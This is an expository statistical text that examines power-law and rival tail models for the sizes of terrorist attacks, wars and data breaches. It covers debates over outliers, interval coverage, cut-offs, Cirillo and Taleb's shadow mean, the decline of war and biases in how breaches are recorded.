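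Estimating the threshold widens the power-law interval to 18–67 percent. The estimated threshold is 9 or 10 deaths in about half of the resampled records, but 4 or 5 in 15 percent of them, where the tail is much heavier, with an average index of 1.21. Clauset and Woodard attribute this split to a slight curve in the data, which may come from mixing different types of attack. They did not estimate the threshold for the other two models, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

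The estimate also depends on the choice of records. The Global Terrorism Database, a larger catalogue with a broader definition of terrorism, lists 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007. A power law fitted to these attacks gives a 53 percent chance, with an interval of 12 to 85 percent, but the power law fails the goodness-of-fit test at the usual limit of 0.1. Clauset and Woodard suspect that it fails because the catalogue contains many round numbers.

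In the RAND-MIPT data, fitting each type of weapon separately raises the estimated total chance from 35 to 56 percent. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate is 3 percent if the algorithm sets the threshold and 23 percent if it is fixed at 10. Clauset and Woodard call their conclusion highly robust, which is fair for the claim that the chance exceeds 1 percent, but these estimates range from 3 to 56 percent.

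### Why the models agree at this size

The three models give similar answers because they describe the same 994 or so attacks, and 2,749 deaths is not far beyond the range of those attacks on a logarithmic scale. Severity rises by a factor of 50 from the threshold to the Sinjar bombings and by a further factor of 5.5 from there to the New York attack, so the curves diverge little over that last stretch.

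The log-normal can approximate the power law here only with unusual parameters. With μ ≈ −10.4 and σ ≈ 3.2, it reproduces both the published 11 percent and the average log severity that the power law implies. Its local density exponent then rises from about 2.3 at ten deaths to 2.8 at 2,749, while the power law's exponent is 2.4 throughout.

The two models differ by a factor of 3 at the size that Clauset and Woodard studied, and the small difference in curvature widens this gap for larger attacks. For an attack ten times as deadly as New York in a record of this length, the power law gives a 1.5 percent chance and this log-normal about 0.12 percent, a factor of about 12. For an attack 100 times as deadly, the chances are about 1 in 1,650 and 1 in 130,000, a factor of about 80. The models' agreement about 2001 is therefore no reason to trust either one's estimate for an attack that kills hundreds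 of thousands.

### When the tail starts higher

*The Annals of Applied Statistics* printed six responses with the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter's (2013) response most strongly challenged the claim that the attack was no outlier. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, which has one more parameter than the power law, and, like Clauset and Woodard, left out the New York attack.

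| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Shape ξ | Chance of a 2,749-death attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 9% | 3–18% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0–7% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 | 0–0.2% |

The usual diagnostic for this distribution plots the average excess over a threshold against the threshold. The plot should be straight where the model holds. Reich and Porter judge from it that 10 deaths is too low a threshold and that 100 is clearly high enough. They compare the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the data but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. They doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to that of 11 September.

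A power law with an index of 1.4 predicts roughly 100 attacks with more than 50 deaths, just under 40 with more than 100, and about four with at least 500. Excluding the New York attack, the record contains 102, 33 and one. The power law fits very well up to 50 deaths, a range that includes nine in ten of the tail attacks, but it predicts more of the deadliest attacks than were recorded. The shortfall in attacks with at least 500 deaths could be chance, since a count of one or none when four are expected occurs a little less than one time in ten.

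The near-zero estimate also depends on leaving out the New York attack. The other 33 attacks above 100 deaths exceed that level by about 95 deaths on average. If New York were included, it would account for nearly half of the total excess, and the fitted tail would be far heavier. Leaving it out is reasonable for testing whether it resembles the other attacks, but there is no reason to discard the only example when forecasting the next such attack. Thirty-three events are also few for estimating a tail. The 90 percent interval for ξ from these events runs from −0.45 to 0.25, which includes both a hard maximum and a power law with an index of 4.

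Mohler (2013) found a similar bend in attacks with explosives, the weapon type with the highest estimated chance (37 percent). The fitted power law describes the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly, and these bombings barely affect which threshold the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule selects. A power law with a second slope above 80 deaths fits better (p = 0.07) and lowers the estimated chance to about 4 percent. But Mohler chose the break by eye, so the p-value overstates the evidence for it, and he concedes that the 43 bombings above the break may be too few.

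Schoenberg (2013) suggests trying a tapered Pareto distribution, a power law whose tail eventually falls exponentially. Seismologists use it for earthquakes. The New York attack might be an outlier under it, but Schoenberg did not fit the distribution.

Whether the attack was an outlier therefore depends on the model. It was not an outlier under the three models that Clauset and Woodard fitted to the whole database. Under a generalized Pareto distribution, it was borderline with a threshold of 50 deaths and a clear outlier with a threshold of 100.

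### Intervals that miss the truth

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) used simulated data, for which they could calculate the true chance, to check whether the 90 percent bootstrap intervals contain it 90 percent of the time. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 events from each of three distributions and ran Clauset and Woodard's code on every sample twice, once with the threshold set to 10 and once with it estimated.

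| Simulated distribution | Coverage, threshold given | Coverage, threshold estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 upwards, a = 1.4 | 89% | 91% |
| Real attacks below 10 deaths, power law above | 64% | 90% |
| Generalized Pareto with the same limiting index | 92% | 71% |

In two of the six set-ups, the intervals missed the true chance far more often than they should have. One of these set-ups used the generalized Pareto distribution, which approaches a power law gradually and so has no exact threshold. Cui and colleagues report that the algorithm tended to pick thresholds that were too low and tails that were too heavy. Its intervals then overstate the risk, which plausibly explains the failure. Real data probably resemble this case more than the exact power law, for which the intervals worked.

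The 64 percent coverage is harder to explain. Cui and colleagues suggest that fixing the threshold hides some of the uncertainty about where the tail begins, but the power law in this simulation did begin at 10, so fixing the threshold there should have hidden none. When the threshold was estimated instead, coverage on the same distribution was close to 90 percent. The simulation shows that the procedure can fail, but the cause is not yet known.

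The simulated samples were also much smaller than the real record. In the two distributions where the intervals failed, only about 50 to 75 of the 1,000 events exceeded ten deaths, compared with 994 in RAND-MIPT. Coverage for the real data could be better or worse than in the simulations, because more data would reduce the chance variation in the estimates but would not remove any error from fitting the wrong curve.

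Clauset and Woodard had tested the algorithm and found it accurate for samples of about 100 or more. They drew those samples from exact power laws, adding a single outlier in one test, so they tested the algorithm in the favourable case where the assumed model is true.

### The reply

Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) does not mention the coverage simulations. It defends the power law mainly as the only tail model with published mechanisms for large terrorist attacks, and argues that models with mechanisms deserve some priority. This is weak support because one of those mechanisms is the model of planning time and intervention that its inventors called a toy, and the rejoinder acknowledges a continuing debate over which mechanism, if any, is correct. Small changes to a growth process can also turn a power law into a log-normal.

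Their other main argument is that flexible models can overfit, especially as a higher threshold leaves fewer events. This is a fair objection to a fit with 33 attacks, but it is much less convincing against the fit with a threshold of 10, because 853 attacks are ample for estimating one additional parameter. The generalized Pareto distribution already lowers the estimated chance from 30 to 9 percent at that threshold.

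Reich and Porter acknowledge that the power-law estimates are much less sensitive to the threshold than their own. Stability is useful, but a model with one free parameter can be stable because it cannot fit a bend in the data. Clauset and Woodard say that modern statistics offers no clear way to reconcile models that fit different numbers of events.

The discussants also question the assumption that all severities are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Schoenberg points out that severities could follow a power law whether or not this assumption holds, so a good fit is not evidence for it. Gill (2013) suspects that the two clusters of estimated thresholds reflect different eras of terrorism.

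Later data support the doubts. According to Security Magazine's *Report Finds 35% Rise in Global Terror Attacks in 2014* (2015), the US State Department counted two attacks with more than 100 deaths in 2013 and 20 in 2014, while the total number of attacks rose by 35 percent. If every attack had the same independent chance of killing more than 100 people, the probability that at least 20 of the 22 would fall in 2014 would be about 1 in 1,400.

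### The forecasts for 2012–2021

To forecast the next decade, Clauset and Woodard put the New York attack back into the record and assumed three possible rates of deadly attacks. The number of deadly attacks per year had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The table gives the forecast chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths.

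| Tail model | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Mohler observes that most of the spread from 4 to 94 percent comes from the attack rate. Changing the model at a given rate changes the chance by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, while changing the rate changes it by a factor of 8 to 15. Mohler fitted a model in which the rate fluctuates around a long-run average and judged the middle scenario the most likely.

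Rates can also change in ways that past records don't suggest. White (2013) gives the example of US presidents. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecast from history would have put the expected number over the next 40 years at zero, but assassins had killed three by 1901.

The middle scenario seems to have come closest. *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), by START, the research consortium that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, reports nearly 17,000 attacks in the peak year of 2014 and 8,473 in 2019. About half of all attacks in 2013 killed nobody, according to Goepner (2014). If that share held, the database recorded roughly 8,000 deadly attacks in 2014 and 4,000 in 2019. But the database had listed almost three times as many deadly attacks as RAND-MIPT for nearly the same years, so the figures comparable with the forecasts are closer to 2,900 and 1,500. The relevant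 forecasts are therefore those between 19 and 46 percent.

No attack in the decade killed as many as 2,749 people. The deadliest on a list compiled by Wm. Robert Johnston was Boko Haram's assault on Baga, Nigeria, in January 2015, which killed about 700. The list omits Islamic State's massacre of 670 prisoners at a prison in Mosul in June 2014, which the State Department, as quoted by CounterVortex, called the deadliest attack since 2001. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 came after the forecast period and killed 1,194 people according to Johnston's list, less than half the New York toll.

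A decade without such an attack is weak evidence about which model is right. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of this outcome was 54 percent under the power law and 81 percent under the log-normal, so the outcome favours the log-normal by a factor of only 1.5. It would take more than seven such decades in a row, at the same attack rate, to favour the log-normal by 20 to 1.

Somewhat smaller attacks are more informative because there are more of them. At the same rate, the power law predicts about seven attacks with at least 500 deaths in a decade, and the log-normal described above predicts about four. Johnston's list has two such attacks for 2012–2021, at Baga and at Mogadishu in 2017, and including the Mosul massacre would make three. Three attacks would favour the log-normal by a factor of about 3. If other mass killings of captives also counted as terrorist attacks and brought the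 total to six, the evidence would slightly favour the power law.

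## Cut-offs and upper limits on the size of a disaster

A pure power law sets no upper limit on the size of an event, although every real harm has a limit. Under a pure power law with the tail index of 0.7 that Clauset and colleagues estimated for wars, one in every 375 wars in the tail would have more battle deaths than the combined population of the countries fighting it. The tail must therefore bend or stop somewhere. For the most extreme catastrophes, where this happens can matter more than the index, and a short record contains almost no information about it.

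### Gradual cut-offs and hard bounds

An exponential cut-off is gradual, making events rapidly rarer beyond a certain scale without ruling any size out. A hard bound H rules out everything larger. If the analyst deletes the part of a power law above H and scales up the rest, the exceedance probability for severities up to H is

P(X ≥ x) = (x^(−a) − H^(−a)) / (x_min^(−a) − H^(−a))

An analyst can often set a hard upper limit on deaths without any data on disasters, by using a census to find the number of people alive. A gradual cut-off also assumes something about events well below that limit, so it needs support from recorded events or from a known mechanism that stops events from growing.

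For a power law with a = 1 and a cut-off at 1,000 times the threshold, the exponential factor in the density is 0.99 at ten times the threshold, 0.90 at 100 times, 0.37 at the cut-off and about 0.00005 at ten times the cut-off. The table shows how this factor changes the exceedance probability, with a hard bound at the same point for comparison.

| Multiple of the threshold | Uncut power law | Cut-off at 1,000 | Hard bound at 1,000 |
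|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 111 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 billion | 0 |

A record of 100 tail events could hardly reveal this cut-off. The uncut power law would produce an average of 0.1 events beyond 1,000 times the threshold, so 90 percent of such records would contain none, compared with 98.5 percent under the cut-off. Finding no event that large is therefore only 1.09 times as likely with the cut-off as without it. The smaller events add a little information, because the cut-off makes them slightly rarer too. Leaving aside gains by chance, it would still take roughly 1,800 tail events for a cut-off in this position to add the 1.35 units of log-likelihood that the usual test requires.

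Either kind of limit makes the mean finite. In this example the mean is 6.4 times the threshold with the cut-off and 6.9 times with the hard bound. At a = 1 the position of the limit matters little, since moving the cut-off from 1,000 times the threshold to a million times only doubles the mean. The position matters much more when a is below 1. With a = 0.63, about the value one study of wars found, moving a distant limit out by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the mean by about 13.

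### Hanson and Shalizi on mega-disasters

Two bloggers argued in 2012 over how far one can extrapolate from such fits. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, wrote *Rah Power Laws* in response to Stumpf and Porter's claim that most reported power laws had failed statistical testing. He said the 2009 re-test had found less than moderate support for a power law in only three data sets, and that no rival distribution fit those three significantly better. He called this "resounding support for power laws". His count is correct only if one treats the ten data sets rated "with cut-off" as support for the power law.

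Hanson used the exponents to rank catastrophes. When the tail index is below 1, the few largest events account for most of the total harm. In 2007 he argued that disasters with lower indices deserve more worry. His list included indices of 0.98 for dollar losses from hurricanes, 0.66 for the area of forest fires, 0.41 for deaths in wars and in earthquakes, and 0.26 for deaths from whooping cough and measles. He used the 2009 estimates to make a new list, headed by wars, earthquakes, religions and solar flares, and said he had not worried much about solar flares before.

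Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and co-author of the re-test, objected in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) that a cut-off makes the mega-events Hanson feared much less likely. The log-normal and the stretched exponential, which the data often could not rule out, also make such events much rarer. Extrapolating from recorded solar flares to a civilization-ending one relies on the pure power law, so weak support for the power law means weak evidence for the scenario. Hanson added Shalizi's point to his post and granted that cut-offs reduce worst-case fears, but maintained that people must still consider the possibility of disaster.

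A calculation shows which records support Shalizi's claim. Multiplying the number of tail events by the fitted chance that an event exceeds the largest one recorded gives the number of larger events that the power law predicts. For samples from a true power law, this number averages about 1, and the chance that it exceeds m is roughly exp(−m). The table gives this number for five records from the re-test.

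| Record | Tail events | Largest event as a multiple of the threshold | Predicted number of larger events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | 1,711 | 716 | 9.5 |
| Californian earthquakes | 11,697 | 79,000 | 8.6 |
| Wars | 70 | 182 | 1.8 |
| US blackouts | 59 | 33 | 0.6 |
| Terrorist attacks | 547 | 229 | 0.3 |

For flares and earthquakes, a pure power law predicts eight or more events larger than any on record. The chance of seeing none is below 1 in 5,000, so these tails fall off faster than a power law. Hanson's new worry about solar flares therefore had little basis in the flare data. For wars, the chance is about 1 in 6, which is not evidence of a faster fall-off. Blackouts and terrorist attacks show no fewer large events than a pure power law predicts.

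Shalizi therefore showed that the re-test gives no empirical basis for extrapolating any of these harms to mass extinction. He did not show that extreme wars or attacks are improbable, and he acknowledged that the war data neither contradict nor support a power law. He also overstated his case in writing that a cut-off was the only way to save ten of the power laws, since six of those ten had passed the goodness-of-fit test without one. Hanson was right that most of the power laws survived the re-test as descriptions of the recorded range, but this does not justify extending them beyond it.

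Ranking harms by exponent also leaves out where each tail ends. A harm with an index of 0.7 and a cut-off at 1,000 times its threshold will almost certainly never reach 100,000 times the threshold, while a harm with a milder index of 1.2 and no cut-off does so in one tail event in a million. Whooping cough and measles had the lowest index on Hanson's 2007 list, but they are not the most likely threats to civilization. The index also depends on how the harm is measured. The index for wars rose from 0.41 to 0.7 between his two lists, and the later figure is based on battle deaths relative to population.

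### Whether wars stop themselves

When the sizes of past events don't show whether a cut-off exists, the way events grow may help. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* examines conflicts between 1946 and 2008, dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. The 188 civil wars that lasted more than a year give 1,415 factors. A tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as an equally large decrease. But civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tended to shrink in the next, and the paper concludes that this tendency limits how large they become.

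The paper finds no such brake on wars between states, where the risk of further escalation persists. This finding rests on much less evidence, 97 factors from 18 wars, and these factors do not differ significantly from those of civil wars (p = 0.16). The two world wars also fall outside the period. Many of the annual figures are a war's total deaths divided evenly among its years, which hides some of the escalation being measured. There is thus some reason to expect a gradual cut-off for civil wars, but no good evidence either way for the interstate wars that have killed the most soldiers.

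### A war that cannot kill more than everyone

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb start from the hard upper bound on deaths instead. They collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths among soldiers and civilians. They also included mass killings under Stalin and Mao. An ordinary tail fit gives these deaths an infinite mean, which is impossible in a world of 7.2 billion people. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform the death counts so that the bound moves to infinity, fit the tail to the transformed counts, and convert the results back to the original scale.

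They first multiply each death toll by the ratio of the world population in 2015 to that at the time of the conflict. With L as the lower limit and H as 7.2 billion, they then replace each rescaled toll y by

φ(y) = L − H ln((H − y) / (H − L))

The function leaves L unchanged and grows without limit as y approaches H. It raises the Second World War's toll only slightly, from 228 million rescaled deaths to 231 million. It would raise the toll of a war that killed half of humanity from 3.6 to 5.0 billion, and the toll of one that killed 99 percent to 33 billion. The transformed tolls have no upper bound, so their tail can have an infinite mean.

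A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the transformed data above a threshold of 145,000 deaths has ξ = 1.59 ± 0.13, a tail index of 0.63. Without the transformation, ξ is almost the same, because no recorded conflict killed more than 19 percent of humanity and the transformation barely changes values below that share. For recorded deaths not adjusted for population, ξ is 1.50 above a threshold of 25,000 deaths, a tail index of 0.67.

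Mapping the fitted tail back to the bounded scale gives what Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean, because it is not visible in the data. With c = aσ/H, where σ is the fitted scale, it is

L + (H − L) e^c c^a Γ(1 − a, c)

They report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths for conflicts above the threshold, 2.08 times the sample mean of 17.7 million. They conclude that a simple average of past wars seriously understates the risk.

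In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015), Taleb and Cirillo present the method in general form and also suggest it for bank losses and environmental damage. They later applied it to pandemic deaths in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020).

### How much the shadow mean depends on

The reported ratio is hard to reproduce. Putting the published parameters into the published formula gives a mean of about 30.5 million and a ratio of 1.7. The higher ratios for lower thresholds, up to 2.88 at 50,000 deaths, look like an error. The reported shadow means for thresholds of 50,000, 100,000 and 145,000 each exceed the threshold by exactly 36.74 million. Under a power-law tail, the average excess must grow with the threshold, so Cirillo and Taleb seem to have reused one set of parameters for all three.

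Sampling error alone can change the conclusion. Moving ξ by two standard errors in either direction, with the scale held fixed, gives means ranging from about 15 million to 55 million, or 0.8 to 3.1 times the sample mean. A later analysis in Taleb's book estimates a heavier tail, with an index of 0.53 ± 0.04, and gives ratios of 3.3 to 3.8.

The estimated mean also depends on how the bound is imposed. Cirillo and Taleb use a smooth function that squeezes the part of the power law beyond 7.2 billion back below the bound. Truncation instead deletes that part and scales up the rest, which gives a mean of about 21 million with the same parameters. Treating every conflict beyond the bound as one that kills everybody gives 34 million. Taleb writes that truncation produces a higher mean than the smooth method, but with these parameters it produces a lower one. All three methods use the same limit,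 and the record gives no basis for choosing between them.

Under the published fit, about 63 percent of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would kill more than 19 percent of humanity, which no war has ever done. About one conflict in 200 above the threshold would be that large. The result therefore depends on the power law continuing, almost unbroken, up to the bound. If the exceedance probability were also multiplied by exp(−x / 720 million), a gradual cut-off at a tenth of the world's population, the mean would drop from 30.5 million to about 13 million, below the sample mean.

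The record can't rule out that cut-off. Its deadliest conflict relative to population is the Three Kingdoms war in third-century China, at 1.35 billion rescaled deaths. If about 400 conflicts lie above the threshold, the expected number at least this deadly is two under the fit without a cut-off and a third under the fit with one. The record has one, which would be unremarkable under either fit.

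Taleb's fit also predicts larger events than any observed, and it passes a test at the 5 percent level once he leaves out the two largest. He takes this to mean that a larger war may not have occurred yet, but a tail that bends downwards would produce the same pattern. The record could also understate the risk of extreme wars, because nobody would survive to record a war that killed everyone. Taleb assumes that the risk of such a war was negligible before 1960 and does not model it.

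### Ancient death tolls and modern populations

The death tolls of the largest rescaled events are also among the least certain. For the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, Cirillo and Taleb use 13 million deaths, within a range of 8 to 36 million. They note that the figure may partly reflect a shortage of surveyors and tax collectors after the revolt, and that the true toll could be a tenth as large.

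To test how much such errors matter, they drew each conflict's toll at random from between its lowest and highest published estimates, which barely changed ξ. They also removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold at random, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of the resulting samples. These checks cover independent errors within the published range, but not a toll of 1.3 million for An Lushan, which is far below the lowest estimate, or a general tendency of old sources to exaggerate. The conflicts since 1500, which make up 504 of the 565, are better support for the heavy tail. Their ξ is 1.47 with rescaling and 1.41 without, so the high ξ doesn't depend on the older conflicts, although the most extreme rescaled values come from them.

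In actual deaths, the Second World War is the deadliest conflict in the record, at 73 million. Rescaling multiplies its toll by only 3 but the Three Kingdoms toll by 36, which makes the Three Kingdoms war about six times as deadly as the Second World War. This assumes an ancient war would have killed the same share of today's population, although Cirillo and Taleb observe that a Roman war could not have reached the Americas. They rescale to allow comparison with earlier work, but they criticize the practice for making violence seem to decline.

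Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, argues that dividing war deaths by world population wrongly assumes that doubling Canada's population would proportionally raise the violence of a war in Yemen. He finds little evidence that conflicts grow in this way. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, reports that wars between 1816 and 2007 did not become more severe despite strong population growth. That fits Clauset's view, but it could also be that larger populations made wars deadlier while something else made them milder.

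Leaving out the adjustment creates a different problem because unscaled tolls do not share an upper bound. An ancient war could not have killed 7.2 billion people. Cirillo and Taleb's ratios for unscaled deaths range from 1.6 to 7.5, which is too wide to determine how far the sample mean falls short.

### Replies on the decline of war

Cirillo and Taleb also used their record against the idea of a "long peace" since 1945. Conflicts with at least 5 million actual deaths came 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of going 60 years without one is about one in two, so the recent lack of one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb calls the drop after 1945 an optical illusion, since almost any period looks peaceful if it starts just after the largest war.

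The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* describes a historical decline in violence, had already replied to an earlier essay by Taleb in November 2012, according to This View of Life (2012). In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker says that his book describes the past and that he explicitly denies in it that major wars have become impossible. He sees no meaningful way to sum up the danger in one number, because wars may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive. The shadow mean is an attempt at such a number, and Pinker's objection has some force because the shadow mean is sensitive to unseen wars. His case for a real change also rests on evidence that a list of death tolls leaves out, such as shorter military service and the near-disappearance of territorial conquest.

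Clauset tested whether large wars had become less frequent, using 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. Only five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began in the 64 years from 1940, compared with 19 in the 117 years before. He simulated alternative histories by keeping the actual starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the whole record. In 62 percent of these histories, some stretch of 64 years was at least as peaceful as the one from 1940. But he calculates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another century before it became statistically significant. The test would therefore probably miss a real improvement, so its result is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

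In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel attribute part of Clauset's result to the data he used, the Correlates of War list. For early wars, the list includes only those between states that Britain or France recognized, so it omits the Opium Wars. It also starts too late to include the Napoleonic Wars. Both omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel analyze 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and find a large fall in the rate of new wars after 1950. Taleb's objection to starting just after the largest war applies less to their analysis because it counts wars as well as deaths. However, earlier studies of many of the same wars had singled out 1950, so the choice of year was not independent of the data.

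Wars can become less frequent without any change in the tail of their size distribution. Clauset puts the chance of an interstate war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43 percent over 100 years if nothing has changed. If wars now start half as often but are just as likely to grow, the chance is still about 25 percent.

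## Records that mix, miss or merge events

The estimates and tests described so far assume that severities are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that every event above the threshold was equally likely to be recorded. Records of cyber losses violate these assumptions in several ways, which helps explain why published tail indices for data breaches range from 0.3 to 0.7 and why some researchers prefer a log-normal distribution.

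### Breaches that come in clusters

Altmann lists the assumption of independence among the recurrent issues in debates over statistical laws. Suppose events come in groups of four with the same severity, as when one attack hits four similar firms. The Hill estimate stays about right, because recording each severity four times leaves the average log severity unchanged. But 100 recorded events then carry only as much information as 25, so the true standard error is twice a/√n. Chance gaps between the data and the fitted curve also double, so the goodness-of-fit test will reject most samples even when the power law is true. The likelihood ratio test overstates the evidence, because the copies double z without adding any information.

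Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, looked for dependence among US data breaches from 2005 to September 2015. Breach sizes, measured by the number of personal records exposed, did not differ between days with many announcements and days with few, and the size of one breach did not help to predict the size of the next. But daily counts varied far more than they would if breaches were independent and occurred at a constant rate (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰), perhaps because different groups of attackers work at different rates or because firms like to announce bad news on Fridays. Such clustering matters more for an insurer's total losses in a bad year than for the shape of the tail.

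### A tail that changes over time

The first major study of breach sizes, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010; preprint 2008), found no change in the tail over time. It analysed 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the United States, and estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for losses above about 70,000 records. The rate of breaches had risen steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distributions of sizes before and after that date differed by no more than chance would explain. This check was not very sensitive, since comparing the quantiles of different samples gave a slope of 0.9 ± 0.3, where 1 means no change.

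Later studies disagreed. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, fitted 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records and found that the index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in size over nearly the same years, even among breaches of at least 500,000 records.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, offer a partial explanation. They used 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from January 2005 to September 2017, and separated hacks by outsiders from accidental disclosures, lost hardware and theft by insiders. Only the hacks grew worse. The tail index for hacks, estimated from 50 at a time, fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Edwards and colleagues had grouped 469 hacks with 282 insider breaches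 and 30 cases of card fraud, which could have diluted the trend. Their data also stopped two years earlier.

With 50 events, the textbook standard error is about 0.09 for an index of 0.65 and 0.05 for an index of 0.35. The fall from 0.65 to 0.35 is therefore about three standard errors, which is good evidence that the index changed but leaves the size of the change uncertain.

An analyst who ignores a change in the tail index gets a forecast that fits neither period. If the older half of the events follows a power law with an index of 0.65 and the newer half follows one with an index of 0.35, a single fit gives about 0.46. Under that fit, 1 in 23 events exceeds 1,000 times the threshold, but under the newer index 1 in 11 does. At a million times the threshold, the pooled fit understates the current risk by a factor of about four.

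Forecasts that allow for the change are still imprecise. In mid-2018, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette predicted a median of 0.5 billion hacked records in the US for the second half of the year, with a 10 percent chance of more than 5.4 billion. The count by May 2019 was about 4.5 billion, nine times the median but still within the predicted range.

### Log-normal fits to the same breaches

Edwards and colleagues compared the sizes of 2,253 breaches with more than 20 distributions. The log-normal passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (p = 0.21), and all the others failed, including the power law. But they fitted each distribution to breaches of all sizes, and nobody had claimed that breaches of a few hundred records follow a power law. They accept that the power-law tail reported by Maillart and Sornette is indistinguishable from the tail of their own log-normal.

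Their parameters support this. For malicious breaches, the log-normal has a median of 3,141 records and a σ of about 3.3. With unlimited data from this distribution and a threshold of 70,000 records, the Hill estimate would be about 0.57. The published value of 0.7 ± 0.1 is less than one and a half standard errors away.

The two models differ more for the largest breaches. Edwards and colleagues report about 73 malicious breaches a year. At that rate, their log-normal gives about a 1 percent chance that at least one breach in 13 years exposes 3 billion records or more. A power law with an index of 0.57 above 70,000 records gives about a 31 percent chance. The data to September 2017 include a hack of exactly that size. This is evidence against a log-normal with fixed parameters, but a log-normal whose parameters changed over time to make huge breaches more likely could also explain it.

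For hacks since 2014, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette found that a log-normal and a power law with a hard upper limit fit about equally well. They reject the pure power law at p < 0.01, but this probably overstates the evidence because they set the upper limit at the largest hack on record, which improves the fit even when the pure power law is true. A more direct check is to count how many hacks larger than the record the pure power law predicts. With 167 hacks above 25,000 records and an index of 0.35, it predicts about 2.8 above 3 billion. The chance of seeing none is about 6 percent, so there is modest evidence that the tail may fall off faster than a pure power law.

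### Pooling different kinds of event

A mixture can look like a power law even if none of its parts has a heavy tail. Suppose that breach sizes are exponential within each of three groups of firms. Small firms suffer 90 percent of breaches, with an average of 10,000 records; medium firms suffer 9 percent, with an average of 100,000; and large firms suffer 1 percent, with an average of 1 million. About 42 percent of all breaches exceed 10,000 records, 4.2 percent exceed 100,000 and 0.37 percent exceed 1 million. The share falls roughly tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, as under a power law with an index of 1. If the pattern continued, 1 breach in 2,700 would exceed 10 million records. The true figure is 1 in 2.2 million, because there is no fourth group of still larger firms.

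Pooling different types of events can also hide a heavy tail. If 90 percent of events have a tail index of 1.5 and 10 percent have an index of 0.5, a single fit gives 1.25. That fit implies that 1 event in 5,600 exceeds 1,000 times the threshold, but the true share is 1 in 310. The fit mostly reflects the milder events because they are more common, even though the rarer type produces nearly all the events above that level.

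Maillart and Sornette explain their power law by a mixture of this sort. The largest losses in their data grow with the number of employees S roughly as S^1.3. Organisation sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, so the chance that an organisation has more than S employees is roughly proportional to 1/S. If a breach typically exposes a fixed share of the largest possible loss, the chance of losing at least V records is proportional to V^(−1/1.3), or about V^(−0.77), which is close to the observed index. On this account, the power law arises from the mix of victims, and no single firm can lose more records than its own database holds.

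Later estimates do not support the exponent of 1.3. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found that the size of the largest breaches grows as a company's market value to the power of 0.66, and stops growing above $10 billion. If market values also followed Zipf's law, the same argument would give an index of 1.5. Edwards and colleagues found no significant link between a university's enrolment and the size of its breaches.

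Tests for whether types of loss can be pooled have little power when some types are rare. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) compared one joint model of dollar losses with separate models for each type of cyber event. Vuong's test showed no significant difference between the two approaches, and the researchers infer that the types cannot be distinguished in their tails. Their data include 1,417 losses from unauthorised contact or disclosure but only six from industrial control systems, so large differences between types could easily go undetected.

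### How selective reporting changes the index

Large events usually attract more attention than small ones. Let the true density above the threshold be proportional to x^(−α), and let the chance that an event enters the record be proportional to x^b, with b above zero. The density of recorded events is the product of the two:

x^(−α) × x^b = x^(−(α − b))

The recorded events therefore follow a power law with density exponent α − b, and the tail index appears to be a − b instead of a. The tail looks heavier than it is. No test on the recorded severities can reveal this, because they follow a power law exactly, but with the wrong exponent. If the chance of being recorded is the same at every size, b is zero and the index is unaffected, however many events are missing. If organisations conceal the size of their worst losses, b is negative and the tail looks too thin.

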